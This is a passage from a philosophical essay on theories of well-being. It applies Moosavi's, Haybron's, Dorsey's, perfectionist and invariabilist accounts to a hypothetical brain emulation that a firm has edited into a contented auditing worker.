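The figures of 35 and 95 per cent depend on whether the edited copy is human or an auditing mind, and the usual rules for assigning a kind don't settle which it is. Some philosophers think we can judge how a being is doing without knowing its species. Some take the standard from the individual alone, so two goats might have different standards. Others use a category much wider than a species, such as beings that reason or beings that value things, hoping that an edit will not move anyone out of it.

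### The goat with two legs

In 1942 the morphologist E. J. Slijper described a goat born without forelegs. It developed enlarged hind legs, a curved spine and an unusually large neck, and learned to hop like a kangaroo. It lived for a year, then died in an accident unrelated to its legs. Moosavi, in *Natural Goodness without Natural History*, calls the goat Hopper and uses it as an objection to Foot and Thompson. Their view implies that Hopper was defective because goats have four legs, although it managed well with two. Their view also counts the curved spine as a defect, although it helped Hopper stay upright.

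Foot's followers could revise the natural history to say that goats have at least two legs, but then an ordinary goat that lost two legs would have no defect. They could instead treat two-legged goats as a separate sub-kind, as biologists do when a species regularly comes in several forms. But Hopper was only one goat, and Foot's followers rely on what is general among goats to tell a goat's characteristic features from its accidental ones. Moosavi adapts an example from Lott in which a hunter spares a tiger because the fur on its face happens to remind him of his mother. The fur saves the tiger's life, but it is not part of how tigers live. Foot's followers would need a reason to invent a sub-kind for Hopper but not for this tiger.

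Moosavi looks for the difference inside the individual, using the philosopher Denis Walsh's account of purpose. Suppose you walk through a market, notice a shop selling sweet lemons and buy some. On another day you go there to buy some, and you do. But on the second day you would still have bought them if they had been at the back of the shop, or if only another shop had stocked them, and you would have driven if you had been short of time. You would have changed what you did to suit your goal. Walsh thinks this pattern lets us explain an action by its goal, and that bodily systems can show the same pattern without intending anything.

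A tiger's night vision fits the pattern. It would help the tiger hunt in many different circumstances, and other parts of the tiger, such as the reflective layer behind the retina, work towards it. The fur on the other tiger's face helped only by coincidence. On Moosavi's account, a feature F is a natural good for an individual x if it meets two conditions:

- If x had F, then F would serve another natural good of x, and some natural good of x would serve F, in this persistent or flexible way.
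- Neither of these explanations depends on what is good for anyone other than x.

A being can therefore lack something that is a natural good for it. An ordinary goat that loses its forelegs is defective because the rest of its body still works towards walking on four legs, whereas Hopper's body worked towards hopping on two. The condition about other beings excludes cars, because their parts serve people who want to travel.

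A marble that keeps rolling back to the bottom of a bowl gains nothing by it, like the stick pinned against a rock, so we need some plausible assumptions about what is good for a being before we can apply Moosavi's account. She also offers it as an account of soundness and defect. That may help us understand welfare, but it is not a theory of welfare, so we have to extend it to judge how the edited worker is doing.

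### Edits that leave needs behind

The worker is organised identically in the late edit, the early edit and the edited line, so Moosavi's account implies the same verdict on all three. It also avoids Woodcock's worry that people could choose their own life forms, because the standard depends on how an individual works, regardless of what it calls itself. But the verdict depends on how thorough the edit was.

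Suppose the firm removed the worker's wish for company but missed other parts of the system that sought it. The worker never asks to see anyone. But after three days alone it loses concentration, and it recovers whenever a colleague replies to a query. It starts wording its queries to need longer replies, and when the firm automates the replies, the worker finds reasons to query clients instead. Parts of the worker still seek company flexibly, and company still helps it function. The worker therefore needs company even though it no longer wants any, which makes it like the ordinary goat that lost two legs.

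If the firm then completes the edit, nothing in the worker tends towards company, and solitude no longer disturbs it. On Moosavi's account, friendship is no more a natural good for this worker than walking on four legs was for Hopper. So a complete edit resets the standard, while a partial one leaves the worker defective by a standard it still has.

Auditing could become one of the worker's natural goods, but not if we could explain its point only by the firm's profits. The worker also enjoys auditing, and some of Foot's followers count enjoyment as a good for any creature that can feel. The enjoyment holds the worker's attention, which improves its auditing. Moosavi allows an organism's goods to support one another in a circle like this, and they need not all lead to survival. It doesn't matter that the firm designed the circle for its own benefit, since a Merino sheep also has ends of its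 own even though people bred it for wool.

But the firm, like the surgeon who cuts out a little more, can turn a defective worker into a sound one by destroying more of it. Moosavi accepts a similar result for tigers. A tiger whose eyes lack one of the parts needed for night vision is defective, but if it lacks every part that distinctively contributes to night vision, night vision is not a natural good for that tiger. She could reply that the second tiger is still doing badly in another way, because it needs to eat and will probably hunt badly. Hopper was sound because its unusual body served the same ends as other goats' bodies.

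This reply helps less in the worker's case. If friendship is good for people only because it brings them help and security, the firm's server may provide these another way. But if friendship is also good in itself, the worker has no substitute for it. The edit removed both the good and everything in the worker that aimed at it, and this does not count as a defect on Moosavi's account.

Moosavi wants an account that tolerates such differences because she doubts that we should call someone defective just because human beings generally hear. Her example is a person who has been deaf from birth, is happy to be deaf, and has a signed language as a first language. She also notes that deaf people enjoy some goods that hearing people do not. The firm could defend its worker's unbroken absorption in auditing in the same way. But one can accept her point about deafness without agreeing with the firm,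 because the worker has only its ledgers, while the deaf person has friends, interests and a community.

### Haybron on emotional nature

Daniel Haybron also takes the standard from the individual, but he looks at what makes that individual happy. In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness*, he argues that well-being includes fulfilling one's own emotional nature. By happiness he means a person's emotions, moods and tendencies to fall into certain moods, so someone can enjoy most evenings and still be unhappy. People differ in what makes them happy, and Haybron thinks these differences are part of who they are. On this basis, he argues in *Happiness, the Self and Human Flourishing* (2008) that happiness is good for us because it fulfils our nature, whether or not we approve of it.

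Suppose the accountant had a colleague who had always been happiest alone. The colleague might be missing something by a general human standard. Haybron can say that solitude suits the colleague but would not suit the accountant. This is much more plausible than requiring both women to have the same number of friends.

Visak and Balcombe (2013), in *The Applicability of the Self-Fulfillment Account of Welfare to Nonhuman Animals*, identify three parts of well-being in Haybron's account. A person does well by flourishing emotionally, by succeeding in projects connected with her identity and, as Haybron more tentatively suggests, by having health, vitality and physical pleasure. These last goods benefit us simply because of the sort of creature we are, so the account still depends partly on species. Visak and Balcombe suggest counting health and vitality only when they affect a being's emotions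 or projects.

After a thorough edit, the worker's emotional nature is to be happy auditing, and it is happy. Its one project also succeeds, so the worker seems to be flourishing, even though the accountant would have been miserable in its place. A half-finished edit could turn out differently. Visak and Balcombe cite studies in which rats and starlings kept for days in unstimulating confinement responded more pessimistically than animals in richer surroundings. A worker might similarly enjoy each ledger but become gloomier from week to week. On Haybron's account, this would count against the edit even if the worker never realised it was lonely.

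Visak and Balcombe want Haybron's account to cover animals and babies, so they suggest leaving out any aspect of the self that an individual lacks. A newborn has no moral character, for example, so we should not rate its welfare lower for failing to fulfil one. They accept that, on this reading, losing the potential for some aspect of self-fulfilment does not in itself harm an individual, unless the loss is so great that the same individual no longer exists and so loses all future welfare. The late edit would then be either harmless in itself or as bad as death, depending on whether the emulation survived. It is hard to believe that there is nothing in between. If an injury left a mother unable to love her children, most people would think she had lost something important, even if she was still the same person.

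Haybron could reject this reading and compare the emulation's life after the edit with the life it would otherwise have had. But he would then need a way to compare the fulfilment of two different emotional natures, which is the problem of comparing 70 per cent of one standard with 95 per cent of another.

Haybron could also deny that the worker is fulfilled. He adapts the idea of authentic happiness from the philosopher L. W. Sumner. A brainwashed person can be happy, but her happiness may not be authentic. This explains well what is wrong with brainwashing when her own nature survives underneath and would be happier with something else. A half-finished edit might leave the worker in that state, but after a thorough edit there is no other nature underneath.

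If authenticity also required that nobody had designed one's emotional nature, no edited worker could be authentically happy, however well its life went. Parents who help a shy child become sociable also shape her emotional nature, so Haybron would have to explain how the firm's edit differs. His case is strongest for the late edit, because that emulation, unlike the early-edited worker, had already spent a year being happy with its friends before the firm replaced its emotional nature without regard to it.

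### Neanderthals and human essence

If any thorough edit changes the standard, a wider category may look more promising. Dorsey (2024), in *Prudential Perfectionism*, begins with the perfectionist formula that the good for an *x* is flourishing as an *x*. He notes that each of us belongs to many categories. He himself is a human being, a philosopher, an omnivore and a Kansas City Royals baseball fan. He calls the category that determines a being's good its central axiological category. Perfectionists have usually assumed that ours is *human*.

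Dorsey imagines that Neanderthals survived and live alongside humans. The two species cannot interbreed, but they share towns, form lasting friendships and do not differ significantly in intellect or language. If a being's good depends on its species, what is good for a Neanderthal is fundamentally different from what is good for the human next door, which Dorsey finds absurd. He also asks why the difference between species should matter more than the difference between nomads and settled people. He does not think nomads have a fundamentally different good, but he thinks anyone who judges a being's good by the category *human* rather than *nomad* needs a reason for that choice.

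Thompson's followers can partly answer this, as they can with his twin humans. Dorsey's Neanderthals live much as humans do, so their natural history would include most of the same goods. Friendship would be good for both neighbours, but for one because she is human and for the other because he is a Neanderthal. It seems simpler to give the same explanation for both.

The argument helps with unedited emulations. An emulation that has friends and misses the choir is much like the Neanderthal next door, so we can probably say what is good for it without deciding whether scanning counts as descent. The argument helps less with the edited worker because, unlike the Neanderthals, the worker does not care about the same things as its neighbours.

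Perfectionists who choose the human category also have to say which human characteristics matter, just as Kraut had to say which powers do. Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) counts only essential properties, those that nothing could lack and still be human. *Perfection and Success*, by von Kriegstein, explains how Hurka uses this idea to argue that knowledge is good for us. On his view, developing an essential human capacity is good for us, and the capacity to form beliefs rationally is essential. We exercise this capacity excellently by having many true and justified beliefs that are related in complex ways.

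By this standard the worker could be doing very well. It might trace a payment through forty companies and understand how all their accounts fit together, which the accountant could never have done because she found the work unbearable after four hours. Losing the wish for company is unlikely to change the verdict. If the wish were essential to being human, the worker would have stopped being human by losing it, and the human standard would no longer apply. Hurka can therefore criticise the worker for developing an essential capacity poorly, but not for lacking one completely. If the wish is not essential, its loss does not count directly under Hurka's standard.

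The view of Gwen Bradford, another perfectionist, is less favourable to the worker's achievements. According to von Kriegstein, Bradford thinks achievements are valuable because they exercise our practical reason and our will, and that we exercise our will through intense effort. The accountant needed a strong will to get through her fourth hour of ledgers. The worker finds that hour easy because the edit removed the boredom it would have had to overcome, so its audits may be less of an achievement.

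Von Kriegstein objects that neither Hurka nor Bradford has explained why success matters. If a client forges its records so well that no auditor could tell, the worker can reason perfectly and still approve false accounts. It has then exercised its capacities as well as it would have with honest records, but it has neither knowledge nor a successful audit. In von Kriegstein's view, perfectionists should accept that the extra value most people see in success is an illusion, but accepting this makes their theory less attractive.

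They could adjust the theory to include success, just as a critic of the firm could adjust it to include friendship. But von Kriegstein objects, much as Sobel did to Kraut, that a list adjusted to fit our intuitions is no evidence for their theory. They need an independent argument that developing human capacities is good for us. Bradford's *Problems for Perfectionism* (2016) calls the lack of a satisfying justification the deep problem, though it concludes that every theory of well-being faces a similar puzzle.

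### Rational agency

Kant often treated humanity and rational agency as the same thing, and some perfectionists do the same when they ask what is good for us. Dorsey discusses David Brink's version, which follows the nineteenth-century philosopher T. H. Green. Green thought that animals and small children act on their strongest desires and deliberate only about how to satisfy them. A responsible agent can also ask whether a strong desire is good to act on, and resist it if it isn't. On this view, our good consists in exercising this ability well.

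The same standard would apply to rational Neanderthals, aliens, emulations and human beings. To be a responsible agent in Green's sense, the worker must be able to ask whether it should spend its life on invoices, not just work out which invoice is false. The edit left the worker's reasoning intact, but this alone doesn't show that the same standard still applies.

If the worker can ask this question, consider the accountant's old reasons for caring about other things and still choose auditing, it is a responsible agent. It may even be doing well, though its desires rarely conflict. If the edit made the question unintelligible to it, the firm has damaged the capacity that matters most. The worker might behave the same way in either case while it has plenty of ledgers. To find out, someone would have to question it about its reasons, perhaps by asking what would make it right to abandon an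 audit.

Dorsey objects that rational agency seems to explain what we are responsible for, which is not the same as what is good for us. A person might deliberate perfectly and still have a miserable life. Brink and Green can answer that rational agents will value their own rational capacities, so exercising these capacities is good for them. Dorsey replies that this supports his own view at least as well as theirs, because it appeals to what the agents value.

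### Flourishing as a valuer

Dorsey proposes that the central axiological category of anyone who values things is *valuer*. He means valuing something for one's own sake. Someone might value the *Mona Lisa* for its beauty and want people to preserve it, without thinking that its preservation benefits her. But if she values, for her own sake, an afternoon spent looking at it, that afternoon can be part of her good.

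To flourish as a valuer, one must value things well, and the things one values must come about. Valuing well includes having values that fit together, and perhaps being well informed about what one values. Dorsey requires values to fit together only at a given time. As a schoolboy he wanted to be a professional trombonist, and he later came to value a career in philosophy instead, without becoming a worse valuer. He also thinks that we don't always have to be the ones who bring about what we value. If someone does not mind whether she goes to hear Beethoven's Ninth Symphony or her husband puts on the record, she flourishes equally either way.

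This view avoids some of the problems with appealing to human nature. It does not imply that farming is good for people who have no interest in it, and it can explain why spending a pointless afternoon throwing cards into a hat is good for someone who values doing so. Dorsey also argues that what is good for us should have some appeal to us. The philosopher Peter Railton called a view that allows otherwise an "intolerably alienated conception" of someone's good.

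The emulation was a valuer before the edit, and the worker still is if it regards auditing as worthwhile for itself and does not merely crave it. If so, the edit has not changed its central axiological category. But the edit has changed what the worker needs to flourish, because that depends on what it values. The worker values auditing, gets to audit all day and has no conflicting values, so it seems to be flourishing in all three versions. The unchanged category gives little support to the view that the worker has lost something.

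It is not even clear whether the late edit made the emulation a better or worse valuer. Suppose it valued ten things equally before the edit and had seven of them, while the worker values one thing and has it. The worker has a larger proportion of what it values than the emulation had, but fewer valued things. Dorsey says that flourishing depends on the extent to which what we value comes about. "Extent" could mean the proportion or the amount, and the firm's argument works only if it means the proportion.

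Dorsey leaves room for a different verdict because he allows that some ways of valuing may be inappropriate. He mentions Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. If not minding that pain makes someone a worse valuer, perhaps not valuing friendship does too. The worker would then be doing badly as a valuer, even though it has everything it values. But Dorsey does not commit himself to the claim that some ways of valuing are inappropriate. And if it is inappropriate not to value friendship, that fact explains what is wrong with the worker's life, while the worker's being a valuer explains only why the fact applies to it.

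A more extreme edit could also stop the worker from being a valuer, if the firm left it able to enjoy auditing but unable to regard anything as worthwhile. Dorsey thinks that infants, cats and some people with cognitive impairments need a different category, and he leaves open what that category should be. If it were *being that can feel pleasure*, the edited worker could be doing very well by its new standard, and the firm would again have improved the verdict by removing a capacity.

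### One theory for every subject

In *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018), Eden Lin argues that the same theory of welfare is true of every being that has welfare. He thinks the differences between these beings, however large, do not count against this view. A hedonist, for example, can apply one theory to a cat and an accountant and conclude that hunting is good for the cat and singing is good for the accountant, because that is what each enjoys.

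A theory with several basic goods can be invariabilist too. Suppose that pleasure, knowledge and friendship are good for anyone who has them. A hen will never have much knowledge, so its life will contain less of that good than a person's. We can explain this without a special theory for hens. We also don't have to pity every hen, since McMahan has shown how a being can have a low level of well-being without being unfortunate.

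Sumner makes a weaker demand, which Visak and Balcombe use to test Haybron's account. He says that a theory of welfare should apply to children and animals as well as to adults, because we use exactly the same concept of welfare when we say that a cat is doing well and when we say that a friend is. But two people can share a concept and disagree about what satisfies it, so having one concept of welfare doesn't prove that one theory is true of every subject.

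If any general formula counts as a theory, invariabilism rules out very little. "Every being does well by living as its kind does" also applies to everyone, and someone who thinks the worker is an auditing mind could accept it. Invariabilism is more informative as a claim about which things are good in themselves. If friendship is good in itself for a human being, it is then also good in itself for an auditing mind that has friends, and writing a new natural history for that mind would not change this.

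This gives us a common scale for comparing the emulation with the worker. Suppose the emulation's year contained 40 units of good from pleasure and 30 from friendship. If the worker's year of auditing contains 60 units from pleasure and none from friendship, the edit made its life worse by 10 units a year. If it contains 80 units from pleasure and still none from friendship, the edit made its life better by 10 units. A hedonist would count only the pleasure and call the edit an improvement in both cases. We can make these comparisons without knowing what kind of being the worker is, though someone still has to decide what belongs on the list and how much each good is worth.

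A follower of Groll and Lott will object that something might be good only for creatures of a certain kind. If an intelligent animal belongs to a species whose members have always lived alone, it seems odd to say that its life lacks something because it has no friends. The invariabilist can reply that the animal might be unable to form a friendship, just as a hen cannot do mathematics, but that if it could form one and enjoy it, the friendship would be good for it. This reply is harder to reject in the worker's case, because the worker remembers having friends and enjoying their company.
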